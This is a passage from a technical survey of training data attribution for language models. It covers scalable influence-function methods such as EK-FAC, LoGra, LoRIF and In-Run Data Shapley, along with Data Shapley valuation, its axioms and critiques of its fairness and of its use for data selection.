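EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for the inverse so much that most of what remains is computing training gradients, and the simplest way to reduce that is to compute fewer of them. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues first ran a text search that scored sequences by the words they shared with the query, then computed influence only for the top 10,000. This misses influential documents that share few words with the query. Bao and colleagues select documents with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). This can catch a paraphrase, but it still depends on influential documents resembling the query.

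Query batching avoids the filter by sharing gradient computations among queries. A training example's gradient is the same for every query, so we can compute it once, take its inner product with many different vectors $v$, and discard it. Storing these vectors takes a lot of memory, because each $v$ has one entry for every parameter under study. Grosse and colleagues found that they could replace each layer's part of $v$ with a rank-32 approximation, the product of two thin matrices, with almost no change in the scores. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so hundreds of queries fit in memory together. They used query batching to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, or about five billion tokens.

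Training gradients also have a compact form, and this one is exact. A layer's gradient for a sequence is the sum of $g\,a^\top$ over its tokens, where $a$ is a token's activation vector and $g$ is its output gradient, so storing these vectors preserves the full gradient. For 512 tokens and the same layer, that is 4.2 million numbers, a quarter of the full gradient's size. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that can compute inner products between gradients directly from these vectors. The computation this takes grows with the square of the sequence length, so for long sequences the library may build the full gradient instead. It estimates how much computation both options need for each layer. On average, it ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

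### Storing compressed gradients

Query batching doesn't help with queries that arrive later, which require another pass over the training data. Several methods therefore compress every training gradient and save it. They use random projection, which multiplies long vectors by a suitable random matrix to produce much shorter ones whose inner products are approximately the same. The curvature matrix of these short vectors is also small enough to invert.

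TRAK, from Park and colleagues, flattens each gradient into one long vector before projecting it, which can require an enormous random matrix. Reducing the gradient of one 4,096 by 4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers would take about 69 billion random entries. LoGra and TrackStar compress the activations and the output gradients separately. If each is reduced to 64 numbers, the compressed gradient is a 64 by 64 table, which also has 4,096 entries, but the two random matrices have only about 524,000 entries in total. TrackStar, designed for tracing facts, also corrects for the optimiser's scaling of each parameter, adapts the curvature matrix to the task, and rescales every gradient to the same length.

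*LoRIF* compresses further by storing each small table as the product of two vectors, so a 64 by 64 table takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. This loses some detail, but the saved space allows a larger projection, which improves accuracy by more than the factorisation reduces it. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, because the full matrix would not fit in memory.

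The next table compares these methods on GPT2-small, trained on 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens. Accuracy is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), computed by retraining the model on random halves of the data. The times are for scoring every training sequence against one batch of queries.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product of projected gradients | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
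| LoGra, small projection | 0.14 | 64 GiB | 16 seconds |
| LoGra, large projection | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, smallest factors | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, largest factors | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

Compression reduces EK-FAC's accuracy by between an eighth and nearly two-thirds, depending mostly on how much storage is available. Even for this small model, 575 GiB is over 2,000 times the size of the training text at two bytes per token.

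For Olmo3-7B, LoRIF's most accurate setting stored about 0.3 MiB per fine-tuning example of up to 1,024 tokens. Preparing 2.2 million examples took 72 hours, nearly all of it spent computing gradients. At the same rates, a pretraining corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 1.4 petabytes of storage and 150,000 hours on one H200 graphics processor. A large company could afford this, but would have to repeat it for every new model because the gradients depend on the model's parameters.

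### Estimating scores without training gradients

A smaller model can learn to approximate influence rankings. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computed gradient similarities for a sample of examples, then trained a small text encoder to give similar embeddings to texts with similar gradients. Scoring a new document takes one pass through the encoder, which can have as few as 68 million parameters. For a target language model with four billion parameters, this was 35 times as fast as LoGra.

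One test measured how well each method found 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, Influcoder scored 0.65, LESS (a gradient method) scored 0.66, and text search scored 0.29. Influcoder took about two minutes, plus four for setup, while LESS took 80 minutes. But Kachler and colleagues report that Influcoder's performance drops significantly on kinds of data it was not trained on. It was also trained on gradient similarities that omit the inverse curvature, so it approximates a simplified influence score.

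Another shortcut reverses the roles of query and training example. The influence formula is symmetric when the measurement is the query's loss, so a small training step on the query, adjusted for curvature, changes the loss on $z$ in proportion to $z$'s influence on the query. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry to avoid computing gradients for the training examples. The paper's method takes ten steps that lower the query's loss and, separately, ten that raise it, then compares each training example's loss under the two resulting models.

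The method needs two forward passes per example and no backward pass, but it has to scan the data again for every new query. It also takes the absolute difference in loss, so it doesn't distinguish proponents from opponents. On four queries for a small model of literary text, deleting the method's top-ranked examples and retraining raised the loss more than deleting those chosen by text search or TrackStar. Four queries are too few to show how well the method works in general.

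### The largest models and corpora

The largest model in published tests by late 2026 has 110 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC and two other methods on it using four H200 processors, but this was a speed test on only 512 training sequences. They compared influence scores with the results of retraining on models of up to seven billion parameters, again with 512 sequences.

*LoRIF* describes a larger search on Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It covers 3.8 million of the model's fine-tuning examples, each cut to 512 tokens. Preprocessing took nearly eight days on two H200s at the smaller of two settings, and scoring 1,000 queries then took under four minutes. Retraining the model to check the scores was infeasible, so the researchers took one more training step on each query's top-ranked examples and measured how much the query's probability rose. It rose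 by 0.26% with LoRIF's examples and 0.18% with LoGra's. This test shows that the examples would help the finished model. It is weaker evidence than retraining that they shaped the model during training.

The largest published search of pretraining data appears to be by Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar. It covered more than 160 billion tokens for a model with eight billion parameters, without filtering the text first. That is under 4% of the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Scores have been checked against subsets of pretraining data only for smaller models and datasets. *STRIDE* (2026), which presents a method based on changing subsets of the data, used 256 subsets to test scores for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens. A word-based text search had an LDS of just 0.09 on the largest of these models.

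### Does better curvature give better scores?

Influence functions for neural networks already differ from what retraining measures, so a more exact inverse Hessian might not bring them closer to it. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. They trained networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and kept them small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix generally had the highest LDS, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix with independent layers, EK-FAC and finally K-FAC.

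The table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight hidden layers.

| Approximation | 10 passes through the data | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix instead of Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Independent layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Kronecker directions, as in EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
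| No eigenvalue correction, as in K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The eigenvalue correction helped at every stage. Treating layers as independent became the most harmful step late in training, and EK-FAC does not correct this. The differences between methods shrank as training approached convergence. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers, and warn that their results may not transfer to larger networks.

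The evidence on whether curvature improves influence scores for language models is mixed. In the GPT2-small comparison, adding curvature to the same projected gradients raised the LDS from 0.06 to 0.31. But in Kreer and colleagues' test on Pythia-14M, EK-FAC did barely better than a plain product of gradients, and Sindlinger and colleagues think gradient similarity may be a better choice than it seems. A crude inverse can even make the scores worse. In Influcoder's toxicity test, DataInf, which uses a simple formula for the inverse, scored 0.15, while gradient similarity without curvature scored 0.63. An approximate inverse is therefore worth comparing with no inverse.

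### Models trained in two stages

Most chatbots are pretrained on a large corpus and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples, but the ordinary influence formula assumes a single training loss. When applied to the fine-tuned model, the formula ignores how fine-tuning changed the effect of the pretraining data. If fine-tuning replaced the model's output layer, the formula can't be computed, because the pretraining loss is then undefined.

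Bao and colleagues link the stages by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to where pretraining left them. In their formula, the final parameters $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ minimise the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty $\frac\alpha2\|\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\|^2$, where $\theta^{\text{pt}}$ are the pretrained parameters. Removing a pretraining example shifts $\theta^{\text{pt}}$, and the penalty passes part of that shift on. Leaving out constant factors, the score is

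$$\tau(z)\propto\nabla m(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top\big(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I\big)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

where $H_{\text{pt}}$ and $H_{\text{ft}}$ are the Hessians of the two losses. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $\mu$, a fraction $\alpha/(\mu+\alpha)$ of the shift survives. With $\alpha=0.0001$, that is 1% where the curvature is 0.01 and 99% where it is 0.000001. Fine-tuning therefore erases a pretraining example's effect in the directions that the fine-tuning data constrain, and leaves it nearly intact elsewhere.

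The penalty is assumed for convenience, since the developers did not use it when they fine-tuned these models. The assumption has some support, because the fine-tuned parameters of two model pairs differed from the pretrained ones by no more than 8% of the pretrained parameters' overall size. In a test of finding the sentences that state a fact, using a model with 560 million parameters, the two-stage scores beat both one-stage scores and text search when damping was small. With heavy damping, the advantage over one-stage scores nearly disappeared, and even the best results were far from perfect.

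In one case, a model with three billion parameters generated the claim that fortune cookies originated in China. According to the top-ranked Wikipedia article, they are not a Chinese tradition, and a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The method found an article on the right topic, but the model is very unlikely to have learned its wrong answer from it.

### Why attribution needs the training data

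All of these methods must run the model, or an encoder that imitates its gradients, on each candidate document, so they can rank only the documents they are given. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, and EK-FAC also needs a sample of the training data to estimate the curvature. A company that offers its model only through a chat window or a programming interface provides neither, so outsiders can't compute these scores for that model.

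A high score doesn't prove that a document was in the training data. The formula works for any text, and for text the model never saw, the score estimates the effect of adding it to the training data. A writer who suspects that a company trained a model on a certain book would need other evidence, such as the company's records of its data.

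## What does the Shapley value measure that removing one example does not?

Two identical documents may each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, even if the model learned a great deal from the pair. The Shapley value accounts for such overlaps. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff that several players earn together. What a player adds depends on who has already joined, so Shapley imagined the players joining one at a time in a random order. A player's share is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every possible order.

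Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, applied this rule to training data. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with a large American hospital, where analysts would pay to train models on patients' records and the patients would share the payment. The players are the training examples, or contributors who each supply many examples. The payoff is a utility function $U(S)$, usually the accuracy on test data of a model trained only on the set $S$. The Data Shapley value of example $z_i$ is

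$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z_i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{z_i\})-U(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $z_i$ to the set $S$. The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of each size, so the formula averages the contributions within each size and then gives all $n$ sizes equal weight. The empty set therefore has the same weight as all the half-size sets combined.

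### Two copies and one different example

Suppose the training data are an example A, its exact copy A′ and a different example B. The utility is 0.6 for A alone, A′ alone or the two together. It is 0.2 for B alone and 0.9 for B with one or both of the copies. The three examples can be added in six orders.

| Order | A adds | A′ adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, B, A′ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
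| A′, A, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B, A, A′ | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.267 |

The three Shapley values add up to 0.9, the utility of the full dataset. Leave-one-out gives A and A′ zero, because each can replace the other, and gives B 0.3, which leaves two-thirds of the utility unassigned.

Leave-one-out still correctly predicts that the utility stays at 0.9 if an engineer deletes only A. The Shapley value of 0.317 is a share of the credit and doesn't predict the result of any particular deletion.

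### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- Null player: an example that never changes the utility of any set gets zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of several scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for those scores. Its value for a whole test set can therefore be worked out one test question at a time.
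- Efficiency: the values add up to the utility of the full dataset (taking the utility of no data as zero).

*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) shows that a family of rules, including leave-one-out, satisfies the first three conditions. Ghorbani and Zou were therefore wrong to write that these conditions fix the formula up to a constant and that leave-one-out violates them. Within this family, only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency. Efficiency makes sense for dividing a payment, but someone looking for faulty data needs only a ranking, so the sum of the values doesn't matter.

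### Estimating the values by sampling

An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, an approach researchers call retraining-based Data Shapley. With more than about twenty examples, the only practical option is to estimate the average from a sample of random orders.

Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm, truncated Monte Carlo, puts the training examples in a random order and adds them one by one. It trains a new model after each addition and records the change in utility. Once the utility is within a small tolerance of its value for the full dataset, the algorithm stops training and gives the remaining examples zero for that order. It repeats this with new random orders until each example's average change settles. If accuracy levels off after 100 of 1,000 examples, truncation avoids nine-tenths of the training runs.

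On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, which are small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true values. On larger datasets, stopping every order after a quarter of the examples gave values that had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with those from complete orders.

Under a standard worst-case bound, estimating the Shapley values of 1,000 examples by sampling, to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, takes about 212,000 orders and 212 million trainings. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound as a baseline. An error of 0.01 may still be too large, because if the utility is accuracy, the values add up to at most 1, so the average value is at most 0.001. Sampling is feasible on small problems because marginal contributions usually vary much less than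 the bound allows for.

Treating groups of data as the players reduces the work far more. With ten groups, an exact answer requires only 1,024 models. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose this to explain a single prediction, with the prediction as the payoff.

### An exact shortcut for nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour model labels a new input by looking at the $K$ most similar training examples. It needs no training, and Jia and colleagues found a way to compute its Shapley values exactly. For one test input, let the utility be the number of correct labels among the $K$ nearest examples in the set, divided by $K$. Sort the training examples from nearest to farthest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th has the correct label and 0 otherwise. Start with the farthest, and work inwards:

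$$\phi_n=\frac{c_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

This works because examples $i$ and $i+1$ are adjacent in the sorted list. Swapping one for the other can change the utility only if their labels differ and fewer than $K$ nearer examples are in the set. The last fraction accounts for how often the set contains fewer than $K$ nearer examples.

Suppose $K=1$ and the labels of three training examples, from nearest to farthest, are correct, wrong and correct. The farthest example gets a value of $1/3$, the middle one gets $1/3-1/2=-1/6$, and the nearest gets $-1/6+1=5/6$. The values sum to 1, the utility of the full set. The wrongly labeled example has a negative value because it lowers the utility whenever it is added after the farthest example and before the nearest.

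Most of the computation is sorting. For ten million photographs, the exact calculation took 203 seconds per test image, and an approximate search for neighbours cut this to 44 seconds.

These values are for a nearest-neighbour model and may differ for other kinds of model. Ghorbani and Zou used three types of model to value the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten cancers. The nearest-neighbour rankings of the centres had average correlations of only 0.32 with those from logistic regression and 0.42 with those from a random forest (a collection of decision trees).

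### What the values have been good for

The best-supported use of Shapley values is finding bad data. Ghorbani and Zou mislabeled 10% to 20% of the examples in three datasets, then checked the examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first. This found the wrong labels with fewer checks than leave-one-out, which did little better than random checking on two of the three datasets.

In a dataset for predicting cancer, removing the patients with the lowest Shapley values made the model more accurate, and removing those with the highest made it much worse. Data from one centre, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease across the whole population, but in the Nottingham data the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly.

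In another experiment, they trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 pictures from an image search and tested it on expert photographs. Deleting pictures with negative Shapley values and giving more weight to those with high values raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%. The comparison somewhat favors the second classifier, because calculating the values required labeled expert photographs that the original classifier had not used.

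### Giving set sizes different weights

Without the efficiency axiom, a rule can weight set sizes unequally. In the three-example dataset, A adds 0.6 to the empty set, 0.35 on average to a set of one, and 0 to the set of two. B adds 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, respectively. The rules below differ only in how they weight these numbers.

| Rule | Weights on sizes 0, 1 and 2 | A and A′, each | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
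| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Data Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.9 |
| Data Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.925 |
| Beta Shapley (2, 1) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.417 | 0.25 | 1.083 |

Beta Shapley has two settings. With both at 1, it is the same as Data Shapley. Raising one gives more weight to small sets, and raising the other brings the method closer to leave-one-out. Kwon and Zou argue for small sets because adding one example to a large set changes little, so noise can hide the example's contribution. In their tests with 200 examples, of which 10% had wrong labels, good and bad examples made clearly different contributions to small sets, but the difference was too small to detect in sets of more than 150. Kwon and Zou report that Beta Shapley outperformed earlier methods, including Data Shapley, at finding wrong labels and choosing subsamples.

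*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) addresses the noise from random seeds, which can be larger than one example's contribution. Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in their seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the ranking from one run was almost useless for predicting the ranking from another. The values of the five mislabeled images also overlapped heavily with those of the rest.

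Their remedy is the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, which gives every subset the same weight. In a large dataset, nearly all subsets contain about half of the examples, so the rule mostly measures contributions to sets of that size. Wang and Jia prove that, among rules that satisfy the first three axioms, it tolerates the largest error in the utilities before two clearly different examples can swap ranks. It also makes better use of each trained model because, as in Feldman and Zhang's method, one can compare models trained on random subsets that contain an example with models trained on subsets that don't.

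In Wang and Jia's experiments with networks whose training involves randomness, Data Banzhaf outperformed both Data Shapley and Beta Shapley. Averaging several training runs for each subset could also stabilise Data Shapley, but that multiplies an already large amount of computation.

### Is the division fair?

The axioms determine the shares only after someone has chosen the utility function. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that this choice leaves a lot of room for arbitrary decisions and cheating.

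Suppose the owners of A, A′ and B decide to square the utility. This keeps the models in the same order, so anyone choosing between them would make the same choices. But A and A′ are now worth 0.248 each and B is worth 0.313. If the owners have $900 to divide, the payment for B rises from $267 to $348, and B goes from the least valuable example to the most valuable. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms. An analyst makes a similar choice when deciding whether to score a model by its squared error or by the square root of that error.

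The small sets that Kwon and Zou favour for their clear signal are also the ones whose utility is hardest to define. Diehl and Wilson describe a regression with 1,000 records and 100 variables, which has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. Data Shapley gives such sets a tenth of the total weight, so the analyst has to decide how to score them, for example by treating them as if they held no data. In a credit dataset, moving the cutoff for "too small" between zero and 10% of the data could change the median person's payment by about five times the average payment, and some people's by about 15 times. Data Banzhaf largely avoids this problem, but Diehl and Wilson found it about as sensitive as Data Shapley to other choices, such as how heavily to penalize false alarms relative to missed cases.

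A dishonest valuer could try several defensible utility functions and publish the one that pays a favoured group most. Diehl and Wilson show that, for several kinds of choice, finding the most favourable one takes little more computation than calculating the values once.

Contributors can cheat as well, by copying data. Suppose Ann owns A, Bob owns A′ and Carol owns B, and Ann submits a second copy of A. The three identical examples are now worth 0.208 each, so Ann's total rises from 0.317 to 0.417, while Bob's falls from 0.317 to 0.208. Carol's rises slightly, to 0.275. But copying doesn't always raise the copier's total. If Bob had not taken part, Ann's second copy would have lowered her total from 0.65 to 0.633.

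*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) discusses an earlier proposal to lower the value of data that resembles other data. That would discourage Ann from copying, but it would also cut Bob's payment even though he copied nothing. Another solution is to treat each owner as a single player. Ann's second copy then adds nothing, and her share stays at 0.317, unless she submits the copy under a false name.

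Even with honest contributors, a person's share depends on who else takes part. When Bob joined, the value of Ann's example fell from 0.65 to 0.317, though her example had not changed. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this dependence on one fixed dataset a fundamental limitation. The distributional Shapley value averages an example's value over datasets drawn from the same source, so the value depends less on who else contributed.

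### Why the most valuable examples can make a poor training set

Many researchers have used Data Shapley to select data by keeping the examples with the highest values. In the three-example dataset, the two highest-valued examples are A and A′, which together have a utility of 0.6, while A and B would have a utility of 0.9. Each copy has a high value because it is useful when the other is absent, but selecting by value would keep both.

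Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, show that you cannot detect this problem from the values alone. In their example, there are three contributors and a test with equal parts from three sources. In one case, each contributor holds data from a different source, and any two of them together score 2/3. In the other case, contributors 1 and 2 both hold data from the same two sources, and contributor 3 covers the third. Contributors 1 and 2 together score 2/3, while 1 and 3 score a perfect 1. All three contributors have a value of 1/3 in both cases, so you cannot tell from the values whether the choice of pair matters.

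Many different utility functions produce the same Shapley values. For 20 examples, a utility function consists of more than a million numbers, and the Shapley formula reduces them to 20. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the utility function can be any function, no method that uses only the Shapley values can beat random guessing at deciding which of two sets is better. The result also applies to leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf values.

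Real utility functions are not arbitrary, and the same paper identifies cases where selection by value works. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers a set's utility, and there are $k$ clean examples, then the $k$ examples with the highest values form a best possible set of that size. Selection by value is also optimal at every size if each example has a fixed weight and a set's utility depends only on the sum of its weights, never falling as the sum rises. The second condition rules out a dataset like A, A′ and B, where the less valuable B is the better partner for A. The first condition allows such redundancy among the clean examples, but it guarantees a best possible set only when selecting all $k$ of them.

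The experimental results are consistent with the theory. On clean datasets, logistic regressions trained on the highest-valued examples did about as well as those trained on random subsets, and far worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When many of the labels were wrong, the highest-valued examples matched or beat the best random subset. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about Data Shapley, since some used noisy data and others used clean data. It also fits Ghorbani and Zou's successes, several of which involved removing bad data.

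### How defenders answer

Some of these objections are to claims that Ghorbani and Zou did not make. They considered it reasonable for an example's value to depend on the model, the measure of performance and the other data. They also wrote that they were not proposing to pay people exactly according to the value of their data, and that their framework leaves out matters such as privacy.

A stronger defence of the Shapley value is that it is the only way of assigning values that satisfies all its axioms. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) present a version that needs no retraining, and argue that the axioms remove any doubt about which attribution framework to use. Uniqueness is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value to other ways of dividing a fixed sum. It is a weaker reason when debugging, because the values don't have to add up to a total, and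 without that requirement the Shapley value is no longer unique.

The Shapley value's uniqueness also doesn't determine the utility function, but contributors could agree on one. Diehl and Wilson themselves suggest that the parties could agree on the specification or that regulators could limit the acceptable choices. If the contributors fix the measure of performance, the treatment of small sets and the definition of a player before anyone calculates a value, most opportunities for manipulation disappear. The division would then be fair in roughly the way a contract is, and people outside the agreement, such as writers whose work a company collected from the web, would have little reason to accept it.

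### When there are many contributors

With a large number of contributors, the elaborate average may simplify. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that under certain conditions the value of contributor $i$ among $I$ contributors approaches

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{I-1}}{I}$$

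Here $n_i$ is the amount of data from contributor $i$, and $\bar n$ is the average amount. The derivative $c_i$ is the rate at which the utility changes as the overall mix of data shifts towards that contributor's data.

Under the same approximation, the leave-one-out effect is $n_ic_i/(\bar n(I-1))$. With 1,000 contributors, each contributor's Shapley value is about 7.5 times their leave-one-out effect, so the two rules would rank contributors in nearly the same order. The approximation improves slowly because its error shrinks only slightly faster than the values. It also assumes that contributors are independent draws from one population, and that the utility depends smoothly on the mix of data and not on the amount. A dataset with a few large contributors, or one where a rare skill depends on a handful of documents, would not meet these conditions.

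## Can Shapley values be computed for large models?

The Shapley value of a training example averages its contribution over every subset of the other examples. For a dataset of 320,000 texts, which is tiny for a language model, the number of subsets has more than 96,000 digits. Sampling does not reduce the work enough. Ghorbani and Zou's sampling algorithm adds examples in a random order and trains a new model after each one. Wang and colleagues needed about four days on an A100 graphics processor to train GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters. At that rate, one random order of 320,000 texts would take about 3,500 years. Even if early stopping saved nine-tenths of that time, a usable estimate would still require repeating the process for many orders.

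Wang and colleagues get around this by applying Shapley values to the steps of a single training run. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the fall in loss at each step among the examples in that step's batch, then adds up each example's shares.

### A separate game for every training step

At step $t$, the players are the examples in the batch $\mathcal B_t$. The utility of a subset $S$ is the amount by which the loss on the query $q$ would fall if the step used only the gradients of $S$:

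$$U_t(S)=\ell(q;\theta_t)-\ell\Big(q;\,\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\Big)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ includes the division by batch size. Wang and colleagues write the utility with the opposite sign, but in the version above, a positive value means the example is helpful. Examples outside the batch get a value of zero for that step. Because the Shapley value is linear in the utility, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values for each step.

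A batch of 16 still has 65,536 subsets, but one step moves the parameters so little that a Taylor expansion describes it well. To first order, the utility is a plain sum over the examples in $S$. Each example then adds the same amount to every subset, so its average contribution is that amount:

$$\phi_t(z)=\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

The value is high if a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on the query.

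The second-order expansion brings in $H_q$, the Hessian of the query's loss. It contains a term for every pair of examples, which counts only when both are in the subset. In a random order, that term goes to whichever of the two joins second. Each example is second half of the time, so each gets half of the term, and the value becomes

$$\phi_t(z)=\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^\top H_q\sum_{z'\in\mathcal B_t}\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)$$

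Near-copies have nearly the same gradient. If the query's loss curves upwards in that direction, each copy in the batch lowers the value of the others. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta=0$, the query's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$, every example in the batch is a copy of the query, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first-order value of each copy is 1.6, however many there are. The second-order value is 1.52 for one copy alone, 1.44 each for two and 0.8 each for ten. Ten copies move $\theta$ to 4, so the loss falls from 8 to 0. Their second-order values add up to 8, which matches the fall in loss, while their first-order values add up to 16.

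This correction applies only to copies in the same batch. If the two copies instead appear in successive steps, the first gets a value of 1.52 and the second 1.23, because less loss remains for the second to remove. Identical documents can have different values because of their order. With batches of 16 drawn from 320,000 texts, the chance that a given copy is in the same batch as the other is about 1 in 21,000, so the correction never applies to most duplicates.

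### The same formula as TracIn

The first-order formula is the same as TracIn-Ideal, the ideal version of the TracIn score that Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020. It sums gradient products over the training steps that used the example. Their practical version computes gradients for the whole training set at a few saved checkpoints, and they used only the last layer. Wang and colleagues point out that the practical version's results depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. In-Run Data Shapley computes the ideal version directly, during training.

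When an example contributes the same amount to every subset, leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley all equal the Shapley value, because they differ only in how they weight the subsets. Data Banzhaf still equals the Shapley value when the second-order term is included. The Shapley axioms are therefore a poor reason to prefer this score to others, and its main advantage is that it takes little compute.

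### The ghost dot-product

In-Run Data Shapley needs the dot product of each example's gradient with the query's gradient, but ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients in a batch. Computing the gradients one at a time would lose the speed of batch processing, so the method uses a "ghost dot-product", which computes the dot products without building the separate gradients.

As in K-FAC, a layer's gradient for a single input is $g\,a^\top$, where $a$ holds the input activations and $g$ the output gradients. The inner product of two such gradients splits into two short ones:

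$$\big\langle g_1a_1^\top,\;g_2a_2^\top\big\rangle=(g_1^\top g_2)\,(a_1^\top a_2)$$

With $a_1=(1,2)$, $g_1=(3,1)$, $a_2=(2,1)$ and $g_2=(1,1)$, the dot products $a_1 \cdot a_2$ and $g_1 \cdot g_2$ are both 4, so the dot product of the two gradients is 16. Writing out the two 2 by 2 gradients, multiplying them entry by entry and summing also gives 16. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the trick replaces a dot product over 16.8 million entries with two dot products over 4,096 entries each.

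The backward pass already produces every $a$ and $g$. The training program adds the query to the batch, runs one backward pass and multiplies these short vectors. It then computes the normal parameter update from the same vectors, without the query's. For text, this method saves memory only for sequences of up to about 2,900 tokens in a layer of this size.

On GPT2-small, computing first-order values took hardly any longer than ordinary training. Second-order values need another backward pass, which roughly doubled the time. Both methods were more than 30 times as fast as computing each gradient separately.

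### GPT-2 on the Pile

Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-small on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, after removing the copyrighted parts. They first checked the Taylor expansions on random subsets of a batch. The first-order estimate of the change in loss was typically within 10% of the true change, and the second-order estimate within 4%.

Next they tested whether a training text is still rated as valuable when the query is a rewritten version of it. They had GPT-4 write increasingly loose versions of three training texts. The loosest version shared only a general topic with the original. For a Wikipedia passage about a band's new line-up, GPT-4 wrote a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. The table shows the average rank of the original among about 320,000 training texts.

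| Query | In-Run, first order | In-Run, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains part of the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

Word matching did best on heavy paraphrases but failed once only the topic remained. Wang and colleagues conclude that owners of training data should be paid even when a model's output does not resemble their work, but three originals are little evidence for that. GPT-4 wrote the queries, so the test measures how training on the original helped GPT2-small predict another model's text. The test also did not include retraining GPT2-small without the originals.

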